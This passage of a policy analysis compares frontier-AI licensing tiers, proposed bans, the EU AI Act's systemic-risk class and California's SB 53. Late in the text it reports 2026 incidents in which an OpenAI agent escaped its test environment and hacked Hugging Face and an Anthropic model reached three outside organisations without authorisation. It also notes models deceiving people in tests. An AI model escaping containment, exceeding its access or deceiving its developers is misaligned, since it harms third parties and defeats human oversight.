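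Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute attacked the same provisions from the other side in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He wrote that open-source projects would have to verify every user's identity and make sure each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe called this false, saying that open projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly. Neither point rebuts Chilson's claim. A developer that pays no fee may still fail a test based on who its customers are.

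Mowshowitz and Chilson agree on what the bill would do but disagree about whether it would be worth it. If high-concern models really could help someone kill thousands of people, a ban on publishing their weights is easy to defend. But the frontier half of the definition makes it more likely that the level also includes models that merely perform well, in which case researchers and small companies would lose a lot. It would have been more honest to state the prohibition openly and confine it to models with a proven dangerous capability.

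### Favouritism

An agency that scores applicants on reputation can favour companies it likes. Mowshowitz says that such a provision could lead to refusing Elon Musk a permit, or to shutting out newcomers, who have no reputation yet. He also explains that the drafters might want it because, if everyone who meets the written rules must get a permit, the rules have to be strict enough to contain a company determined to evade them, and careful companies then have to meet the same strict rules.

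The draft has some protections. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving office. Random selection of judges makes it hard to steer an application to a friendly panel, though two similar applications may get different decisions as a result.

Chilson's strongest evidence is that the agency could tighten its own rules more easily than loosen them. One clause would let the agency bring back a rule that Congress had rejected if it changed a single material threshold or consequence by 20 percent. Mowshowitz defends much of the rest of the proposal but would delete that clause. Chilson also wrote that the administrator alone could shut down the frontier industry for six months. Green-Lowe answered that this power would lapse after two months unless the president approved it. That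 limit makes the power milder, but two months is still a long time for one official to close an industry.

Chilson overreached when he listed weather forecasting among the systems that the agency would govern. Green-Lowe's claim that the bill "explicitly exempts" weather models is also not quite right if those models have to use the fast track. Their developers would only have to fill out a short form, and would not need to do so for a model trained below 10^24 FLOP.

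Events in 2026 weaken the argument that having no licensing law protects companies from official discretion. In June the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress described what followed as "de facto licensing". Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* reports that the shutdown lasted nineteen days and that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 through a restricted two-week rollout. The government has not published its criteria for choosing which organisations got approved access. Under the 2024 bill, Anthropic would have had a deadline for a decision, a panel of randomly chosen judges and a board to appeal to.

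## Which proposals forbid models in the top tier?

The top tier in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft bill might have worked as a ban, but the bill left the tier's definition to an agency. Three other proposals state more clearly which models nobody may build: one from the company Gladstone AI in 2024, one from a British campaign group, and one from two members of the US Congress in September 2026.

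### Gladstone AI's four tiers

Harris and colleagues developed their action plan over thirteen months, after conversations with more than two hundred people in governments, cloud companies, safety organisations and AI laboratories. They wrote it for review by the US State Department, but it carries a disclaimer that it does not reflect the department's views. The plan addresses the dangers that someone turns advanced AI into a weapon and that a system becomes capable enough to escape human control. It would begin with temporary measures such as export controls, and Congress would later create a licensing agency to oversee development.

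The plan illustrated the agency's work with four tiers.

| Tier | Example threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10^23 operations | Development proceeds freely |
| 2 | 10^23 operations | The developer must check the model's score on the MMLU test |
| 3 | 10^24 operations, or 70 percent on MMLU | The developer needs approval to train, and must meet safety and security requirements |
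| 4 | 10^25 operations | Nobody may develop the model |

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics, gave the agency a way to catch models that were more capable than their training compute suggested. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model released in 2024, took roughly 7 × 10^23 operations to train, which puts it in Tier 2. Meta reported an MMLU score of 69 percent by one method of asking the questions and 73 percent by another, so the choice of method would have decided whether the model needed a licence.

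The Tier 3 requirements covered training, monitoring and deployment. Developers would have had to protect the weights from theft, because the plan described a leak at this level as irreversible and a possible threat to national security. This would presumably have ruled out open release from Tier 3 upward. The plan also proposed making developers liable for harm their systems cause, and would have let a company enter Tier 3 voluntarily as protection against such claims. In an emergency, officials could have suspended licences or stopped the whole industry, and companies could have sued for their losses if the danger turned out not to justify the action.

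The proposal bars anyone from developing Tier 4 models for now, on the grounds that the risk of losing control of them is too high. Good security does not solve this problem because it keeps outsiders away from the model, while the fear is that the developer itself cannot contain it.

### How the plan chose its numbers

Harris and colleagues based the thresholds on what they call an "AI breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the best in existence. A longer timeline gives a government more warning. In their example, they aimed for a timeline of 18 months to match GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions.

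A simplified calculation shows the principle. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. Eighteen months is about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds, so an actor who needs that long can perform

(2.1 × 10^25) ÷ (4.7 × 10^7) ≈ 4.4 × 10^17 operations per second,

which is what about 900 Nvidia H100 chips achieve at half their peak speed. To keep the breakout timeline at 18 months, a regulator would have to watch anyone with more hardware than that. If better algorithms halved the compute needed to match GPT-4, 450 chips would be enough, which is why worst-case assumptions lead to low thresholds.

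This method suits the danger of weapons, where it matters how soon a hostile group could catch up. It is much less useful for assessing loss of control, which was the reason for forbidding models in Tier 4. A regulator who learns that a rival needs 18 months to copy GPT-4 can infer almost nothing from that about whether GPT-4's own developer can control it.

### GPT-4 was already in Tier 4

Critics noticed that the example threshold for the ban would have covered models already in use. By Epoch's estimate, GPT-4 had about twice the compute needed for Tier 4, and Google's Gemini Ultra was also above the threshold. A government that enforced the ban would have had to either withdraw these products or let their owners keep them while forbidding anyone else to build an equivalent, which would have given a few companies a legal monopoly.

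The plan's authors replied that none of the numbers were recommendations. They had included them only to show how a regulator could derive consistent thresholds from the plan's principles, and they expected any specific figure to be out of date very soon. The executive summary does say that regulators should set and update their own thresholds.

The reply is fair, but it makes the plan less useful on the most important question, which is where to set the threshold. Almost everyone who accepts a ban at some level will disagree about the level, and a reader who rejects 10^25 won't find an alternative in the plan. A threshold of 10^27 would have kept the same structure but been a completely different policy, because every model of early 2024 would have remained legal.

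### ControlAI's licences and prohibitions

The British proposal, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would turn the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, into an independent regulator. It describes a "three-tiered licensing system", although the licences are for different activities and do not rank models by danger:

- a training licence for any developer whose model will exceed 10^25 operations;
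- a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that operate above 10^17 operations per second;
- an application licence for anyone building on a licensed model, with automatic approval if the application does not make the model significantly more capable.

An applicant for a training licence would need detailed plans for reducing risk, including a plan for shutting down a system that posed an unacceptable risk. The compute licence would require hardware tracking and checks on customers' identities. Its threshold is a thousandth of the one that Biden's executive order set for clusters. About a hundred H100 chips reach it at peak speed, and at that rate they would need more than three years to complete a training run of 10^25 operations. The licence would therefore cover many data centres that could not train a frontier model in a practical amount of time.

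The proposal also says that the regulator would cover models above certain "general intelligence benchmarks", but does not name a benchmark or a score.

The ban is separate from the licences and applies to models of any size. It prohibits AI systems from surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping their designated environments, or improving other AI systems. It also prohibits anyone from developing or deploying a system without a robust safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system's worrying capabilities will stay under control.

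Taken literally, the rule against AI improving AI would prohibit a lot of ordinary work, since developers routinely use their models to write the code for the next ones. A regulator would have to decide how much of this help to allow. The proposal leaves such questions to an AI Security Board, which would define the thresholds and capabilities that require a licence and could order a developer to shut down a model.

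### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence in the United States. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that a system meets the bill's definition if it either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or can plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment and carry out the plan.

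An earlier version, in Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that merely "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, a prosecutor could have argued that some chatbots on sale in 2026 were already illegal.

The bill also has a tier below the ban, "advanced AI", which its section-by-section summary defines as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. Work on these systems would stop immediately and could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Developers would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’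 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

This class is large, with at least 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, according to Sexton's figures cited earlier. A training run of that size costs about $17 million, which companies far from the frontier can easily afford, under the same assumptions as the licensing example above ($3 an hour for H100 chips running at half their peak speed).

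The bill's treatment of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" is less clear. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems that display them. Stan, citing the section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. This difference matters because models already deceive people in some tests and can give some help with dangerous biology. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the characteristics the bill would ban. This objection is strong if the characteristics trigger the ban, but weak if they only trigger closer scrutiny.

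The main definition has a similar problem. It leaves unclear whether a system must beat an average person in most tasks or the best expert in each, which would take a much more capable system. There is also no agreed list of domains. American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids, so a bill that carries prison terms needs to be more exact than a campaign statement.

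The bill has some support inside the companies it would restrain. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". But Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants action on superintelligence, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but called for a more measured approach.

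Casar acknowledged another objection, that a mandatory American pause without an international agreement would leave other countries free to continue. Under the bill, the new department would have to work with the State Department towards such agreements, but the pause would take effect without them. The strength of the objection depends on how far behind the other countries are and how long the pause lasts, and the bill sets no end date.

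### What would have to be shown to raise each ceiling

| Proposal | Ceiling | How it could rise |
|---|---|---|
| Harris and colleagues | 10^25 operations, as an example | The agency revises it as technology and the need for warning time change |
| ControlAI | Human-level ability in general tasks; also any system without a robust safety case | A safety case satisfies the second rule; the first has no stated exception |
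| Sanders–Casar bill | Beating humans in most domains, or the ability to destroy or disempower humanity | Congress changes the law |

None of the three proposals makes evidence of safety the general condition for allowing models in a higher tier. ControlAI asks for such evidence in its safety-case rule, but its proposal as written would not permit a system that surpassed human intelligence, even with a perfect safety case.

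In the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he drafted in March, Sanders quoted, and perhaps endorsed, a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it. His September proposal would make the ban permanent. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objected to this on the day of the announcement (*The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, 2026). He favours a new agency and could accept a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

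Congress can repeal a "permanent" law, so the two versions differ less than their wording suggests. A stated condition would still be better, because researchers would know what they have to prove. Scientific consensus is a vague test, but evidence can at least change it.

The bill's pause and charters can also prevent violations that its ban cannot, because they take effect before training. A developer may discover only after building a model that it beats people in most domains, and by then the developer has already broken the law.

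## How does the European Union divide general-purpose models in two?

The European Union's AI Act has become law, unlike any of the licensing schemes and bans described so far. It divides general-purpose models into only two classes, a lower one for ordinary models and an upper one for models with systemic risk.

### How the split came about

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act graded AI systems by their intended purpose. This approach works for a program that ranks job applicants, but ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, has no single purpose. Negotiators had to fit models of this kind into a draft that was already well advanced.

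In a study for the think tank Aspen Digital on the origins of several legal definitions, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues write that the European Parliament initially wanted public disclosures from the developers of all foundation models, whatever the risk. The Council, which represents national governments, preferred to let companies regulate themselves through a code of conduct because it feared that binding rules would hold back young European firms. France, Germany and Italy argued for this most openly. The Commission proposed tiers, with heavier duties only for models with high-impact capabilities, and a version of that proposal won in December 2023.

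With this division, Parliament got duties for every model, and the governments got an assurance that the expensive duties would fall on very few companies. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) report in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* that the Commission thought the threshold of 10^25 operations captured GPT-4 and possibly Google's Gemini. Lenhart and colleagues suggest that negotiators may have chosen a compute threshold partly to single out the companies with the most money.

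### Two routes into the upper class

Under Article 51, a model belongs to the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are roughly those of the most advanced models at the time. Officials may use benchmarks and other technical tools to determine whether a model has these capabilities, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them.

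Suppose a company reserves enough chips in March for a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations that will finish in September. Article 52 requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model crosses the threshold or the day the company knows that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the reasoning behind the second date, which is that training takes a lot of planning and developers allocate the computing power in advance. The Commission should therefore hear about this model in the spring, before the model exists.

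The company can contest the classification by sending arguments with its notification. It has to show that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the upper class. The arguments must concern the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A promise of good safeguards would therefore presumably not be enough.

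More companies may take this route as frontier models improve. High-impact capabilities depend on what the best models can do, but the threshold stays at 10^25 operations until the Commission changes it. A company that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations in late 2026 can plausibly argue that the model is far from the most advanced, and that the presumption is wrong in its case.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* gives the first of these: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute (or the cost, time or energy used), and the kinds of input and output. The rest, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, are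 benchmark results (including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use), its reach in the European market, and its number of registered end-users.

Reach fits oddly with the other criteria. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and a mediocre chatbot could pass that mark without being able to help anyone build a weapon. Meeting this one criterion does not automatically put a model in the upper class. But Recital 111 confirms that "an impact equivalent" to that of models above the compute threshold can justify designation, so the class depends partly on how many people a failure would affect.

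A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new and detailed reasons, and again six months after each refusal. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notification. It must publish an up-to-date list of all models in the upper class.

### What each class must do

The table combines the duties in Article 53, which apply to every general-purpose model, with those that Articles 52, 54 and 55 add. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) has a similar chart.

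| Duty of the provider | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, open source | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
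| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware from attack | No | No | Yes |

The duties for the lower class mainly concern documentation. A provider of a model in this class could find that the model gives dangerous advice, record the finding in its documentation, and have no duty under these articles to do anything about it. A provider of a model in the upper class must look for such problems and reduce them.

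Systemic risk covers a broader range of harms than American laws do. It includes foreseeable damage to fundamental rights or to "society as a whole", whereas CSIS found that the current American bills set minimums of 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. However, Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that the provider can use either internal tests or independent external ones, as long as it carries them out before first placing the model on the market.

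Words such as "adequate" and "state of the art" leave room for interpretation. A provider can show that it complies by following a code of practice, under which providers of models in the upper class write their own risk tiers. A provider that does not follow the code must show the Commission by other means that it complies.

### What happens to open source

A developer is exempt from the two documentation duties if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use, presumably because anyone can then inspect the model directly. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, the developer must also not make money from the model. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required, since published weights do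 not show what data the model was trained on.

The exemption ends at the upper class. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, but the model is above the threshold, so Meta has the same duties as a company that keeps its weights secret. (Meta has until 2 August 2027 to meet them. EUbusiness gives that date for models already on the market before August 2025.)

The Act permits open release of models in the upper class, which the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft would in practice have prohibited. But the duty to reduce systemic risk is much harder to meet for an open model, because its developer cannot take it back. The developer therefore has to do nearly all of its risk reduction before release, and a regulator who took the duty seriously might conclude that some models should stay closed.

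### Where the lower class begins

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently, but sets no numerical threshold. Under its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission considers language important because it lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output brings.

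The number comes from a recital that describes models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general. By the usual approximation, a model with exactly a billion parameters reaches 10^23 after

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 17 trillion. That is more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, so the Commission has interpreted "a large amount of data" generously. A model with seven billion parameters gets there with 2.4 trillion tokens.

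The Commission first proposed a threshold ten times lower, at 10^22 operations, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission explains in a footnote that it had based this figure on small models from academic groups and research non-profits, and that it decided these models were not typical of what the Act should cover. Even the higher threshold is easy to reach, since a run of 10^23 operations costs about $170,000 on the assumptions used earlier for licensing. By July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used this much compute and another 126 that might have, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

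A model's actual abilities can override both parts of the criterion. A model that only transcribes speech, plays chess or models the weather is not general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 operations to train. A music generator meets the criterion because song lyrics count as speech, but the guidelines exclude it because it can do little else. A small model with surprisingly broad abilities would count as general-purpose.

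Lenhart and colleagues point out that the Commission never explained what it means to perform a task "competently". They also see a trade-off in the guidelines, which the Commission can revise faster than legislators could amend the Act. This helps the Commission keep up with the technology but gives companies less certainty. The Commission's reading is also not final, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

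### When does someone who modifies a model become its provider?

Thousands of companies train existing models further on their own data. If each of them became a provider, the lower class would be unmanageable. The guidelines therefore set a rule of thumb that whoever modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

Take a company that adapts Llama 3.1 405B for hospitals by training it on two billion tokens of medical text. The extra training takes

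6 × (405 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^9) ≈ 4.9 × 10^21 operations.

Meta's original training took 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, so the one-third threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25. The hospital company has used less than a two-thousandth of that threshold, so Meta remains the only provider. To reach it, the company would have to train on about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used, which would cost roughly $21 million in chip time. It would then take on a provider's duties, including those for systemic risk.

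Under this rule, almost no one who adapts a model becomes a provider, and the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that this is meant to happen only in exceptional cases. That seems right for the hospital company. It is less convincing for someone who trains a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. This change may matter more to public safety than training on trillions of tokens of medical text, but it takes far less than a third of the original training compute, so whoever makes it does not become a provider under this test. The original developer has to anticipate such changes in its own risk assessment, but it cannot prevent them if the model is open.

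### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year its AI Office, the department responsible for general-purpose models, worked informally with providers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover above €500 million, the 3 percent figure is higher.

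The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports that the Office also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their Article 55 duties. More than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

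The Office has sources of information besides the providers. It has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a model to complain that its provider has broken the rules, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. These could be valuable because a company that builds on a model may notice missing or misleading documentation long before an official does.

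The first serious test concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, and that the Office then sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Among other things, the Office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

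On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in the laboratory?

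Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that Article 2(8) also takes such work out of the Act's scope. The Act also defines a provider as someone who places a model on the EU market. 虎嗅网 argues that these provisions together create a loophole because the duties depend on release, so a developer can claim to have none for a model in internal testing, however dangerous the model is.

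This could decide the OpenAI case, because the company's technical report found that an "internal-only research model" had the "broadest confirmed role" in the attack on Hugging Face (quoted in Andrš 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

Other parts of the Act make little sense if the duties begin only on the day of release. Article 55 requires a provider to assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The provider has to evaluate the model before placing it on the market, and may have to notify the Commission before training ends. Recital 97 generally exempts models that a company uses only internally, if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The recital, which the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites, makes no such exception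 for models with systemic risk. Andrš concludes that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope because they use it only internally.

The answer probably depends on whether the company was already selling the model when it tested it. If it was, the research exclusion hardly helps, because it covers only the period before a model reaches the market. If the company released the model later, it became a provider with a duty to have dealt with the risks of development, and a break-in during testing is good evidence that it had not. People familiar with the matter similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

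The companies' position is strongest for a research model they never release. A recital helps a court to interpret the Act but cannot add to it, and a model that falls outside the definition of a general-purpose model cannot be a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The Commission could best reply that the model was not confined to research. If OpenAI's staff used it to build or improve products for customers, it may have been essential to a service, which the Commission counts as placing it on the market. If the court rejected this argument, the systemic-risk class would apply to a model on sale that escaped, but not to a stronger model that escaped in the same way while the company kept it for itself.

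### Are two classes enough?

Critics object that models below the threshold cause a lot of harm. Lenhart and colleagues list misinformation, bias, loss of privacy and content that inspires violence, which can come from a general-purpose model of any size. They add that the threshold may encourage developers to improve their data and designs so as to stay just under it, instead of making their models safer. They also find the definition of systemic risk confusing, because it covers only risks "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Much simpler algorithms have discriminated against people for decades, so it is unclear whether discrimination by a frontier model counts as a systemic risk.

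The AI Act can place duties on the wrong party, as an example from Boine and Rolnick shows. If a teacher uses a chatbot to grade students, the chatbot may become a high-risk system under the Act's rules on uses. The teacher or the school might then count as the system's provider and have to manage its risks, while the company that trained the chatbot only has to supply documentation. Moving the duty to the developer would also be difficult, because no developer can foresee every use of a general-purpose model.

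These are real problems, but more classes of model would not solve most of them. The teacher's difficulty comes from the rules on uses. Bias in a small model matters most when someone uses the model to make decisions about people, and the rules on uses suit that problem better than a class based on training compute would.

The case for two classes is mostly practical. Most developers can tell on their own which class they are in. The Commission can correct mistakes one model at a time, by designating a small model as posing systemic risk or accepting a provider's argument that a large one does not. Lenhart and colleagues, despite their criticisms, call the reliance on compute "understandable". They doubt that any definition could cover every risk, and ask whether a regulator should cover most of the foreseeable ones or spend far more trying to cover the rest. Each further class would also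 need its own threshold, and the existing thresholds have already been contentious.

Such a coarse division is harder to defend for the strongest models. A model that barely passes 10^25 operations belongs to the same class as the most capable model in the world. The Act's flexible wording helps, because "adequate" security can mean much more for a frontier model than for one three years behind it, but the provider initially decides how much more. The Act also lets the providers of both models choose between doing their own testing and paying outsiders to do it. A third class could require outside testing of the strongest models without raising costs for the developers of the others.

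## Why do California, New York and Illinois grade developers by size?

California, New York and Illinois classify the companies that build frontier models, whereas the EU classifies the models themselves. Under all three state laws, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have many more duties than those with less. California adopted this rule in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a bill that graded models by the resources used to train them. New York and Illinois then followed California.

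### SB 1047 and the veto

California's SB 1047 had a single class of covered models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have estimated that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, so a company could not have avoided coverage by getting cheap chips. The bill also covered fine-tuned versions of these models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, according to Inside Global Tech.

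Supporters presented the dollar figure as protection for small firms. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page supporting the bill, said that the vast majority of AI startups would have few or no new duties. But the compute threshold already provided most of that protection. Under the assumptions used earlier for licensing, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $170 million, so the dollar condition would have excluded no developer that met the compute threshold.

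Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that this test missed smaller, specialised models, which might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones, and that the bill could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system for important decisions or with sensitive data.

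The first objection is sound. The second is weaker because the bill was about catastrophes, and a model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous even if nearly all its customers use it to write emails. Newsom did agree that the state should act before a catastrophe happened, and he asked a group of academics to advise on how.

### What the expert report said about thresholds

The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, distinguish four things that a threshold can measure:

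- the developer, for example by its number of employees;
- the cost of building the model, including its training compute;
- the model itself, for example by its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities;
- the model's impact, for example by its number of commercial users.

They recommend choosing whichever measure fits the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to protect startups might exempt companies with few staff or little revenue, and one that wants to prevent misuse might use test results. It should then consider how early a developer can know whether it will cross the threshold, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law may fail if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them, and cite an earlier New York rule on AI as an example.

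They agree with Koessler and colleagues that training compute works best as a first filter. They find thresholds based on risk tests or on impact promising but hard to apply. Nobody has settled which tests are trustworthy enough, and the developer of an open model may not know who uses it.

They are most sceptical of general measures of company size, which they call "generally undesirable". The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small organisation could build a hugely influential and potentially risky model. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were fairly small by some ordinary measures, such as headcount. A size threshold might also cover huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

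Three months later, California enacted a law with a threshold based on company revenue. The law is still partly consistent with the advice, because it applies only to companies that have also trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A supermarket chain that experiments with chatbots, for example, has no duties under it. But the law does not address the point about DeepSeek.

### The two tiers of SB 53

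Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Its lower tier covers every "frontier developer", including one that has only begun to train its first frontier model. Later fine-tuning counts towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

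The table sets out the duties in the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Publish its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer | Summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
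| Safety plan | None | Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework; review it every year; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Critical safety incidents | Report them to the state within 15 days; alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | None |
| Models used inside the company | None | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
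| Public statements | Do not mislead people about catastrophic risk | Do not mislead people about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers | Provide an anonymous channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it |
| Civil penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The most important difference, shown in the last row, is that SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties only from large frontier developers. Smaller ones also have duties under the law, but one that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing a fine under it. The main exception is the whistleblower rules, which let an employee sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation.

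The lower tier's release report also contains almost nothing about safety. If a smaller developer finds that its new model gives useful help with a pathogen, it cannot legally deny this in public, but the report does not have to include the finding. The developer could publish required details such as the release date and supported languages, and put the model on sale.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow for both tiers. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone is injured or killed. The other qualifying events are an actual catastrophe and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models in the summer of 2026 would probably not have qualified unless they involved such deception, because there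 is no report that they hurt anyone.

According to its findings, the legislature chose two tiers to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It conceded that these companies might one day build models that pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation might then be needed.

### New York's RAISE Act, before and after amendment

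The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. A frontier model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). A "large developer" had trained such a model and spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that all the duties fell on large developers, so there was no lower tier.

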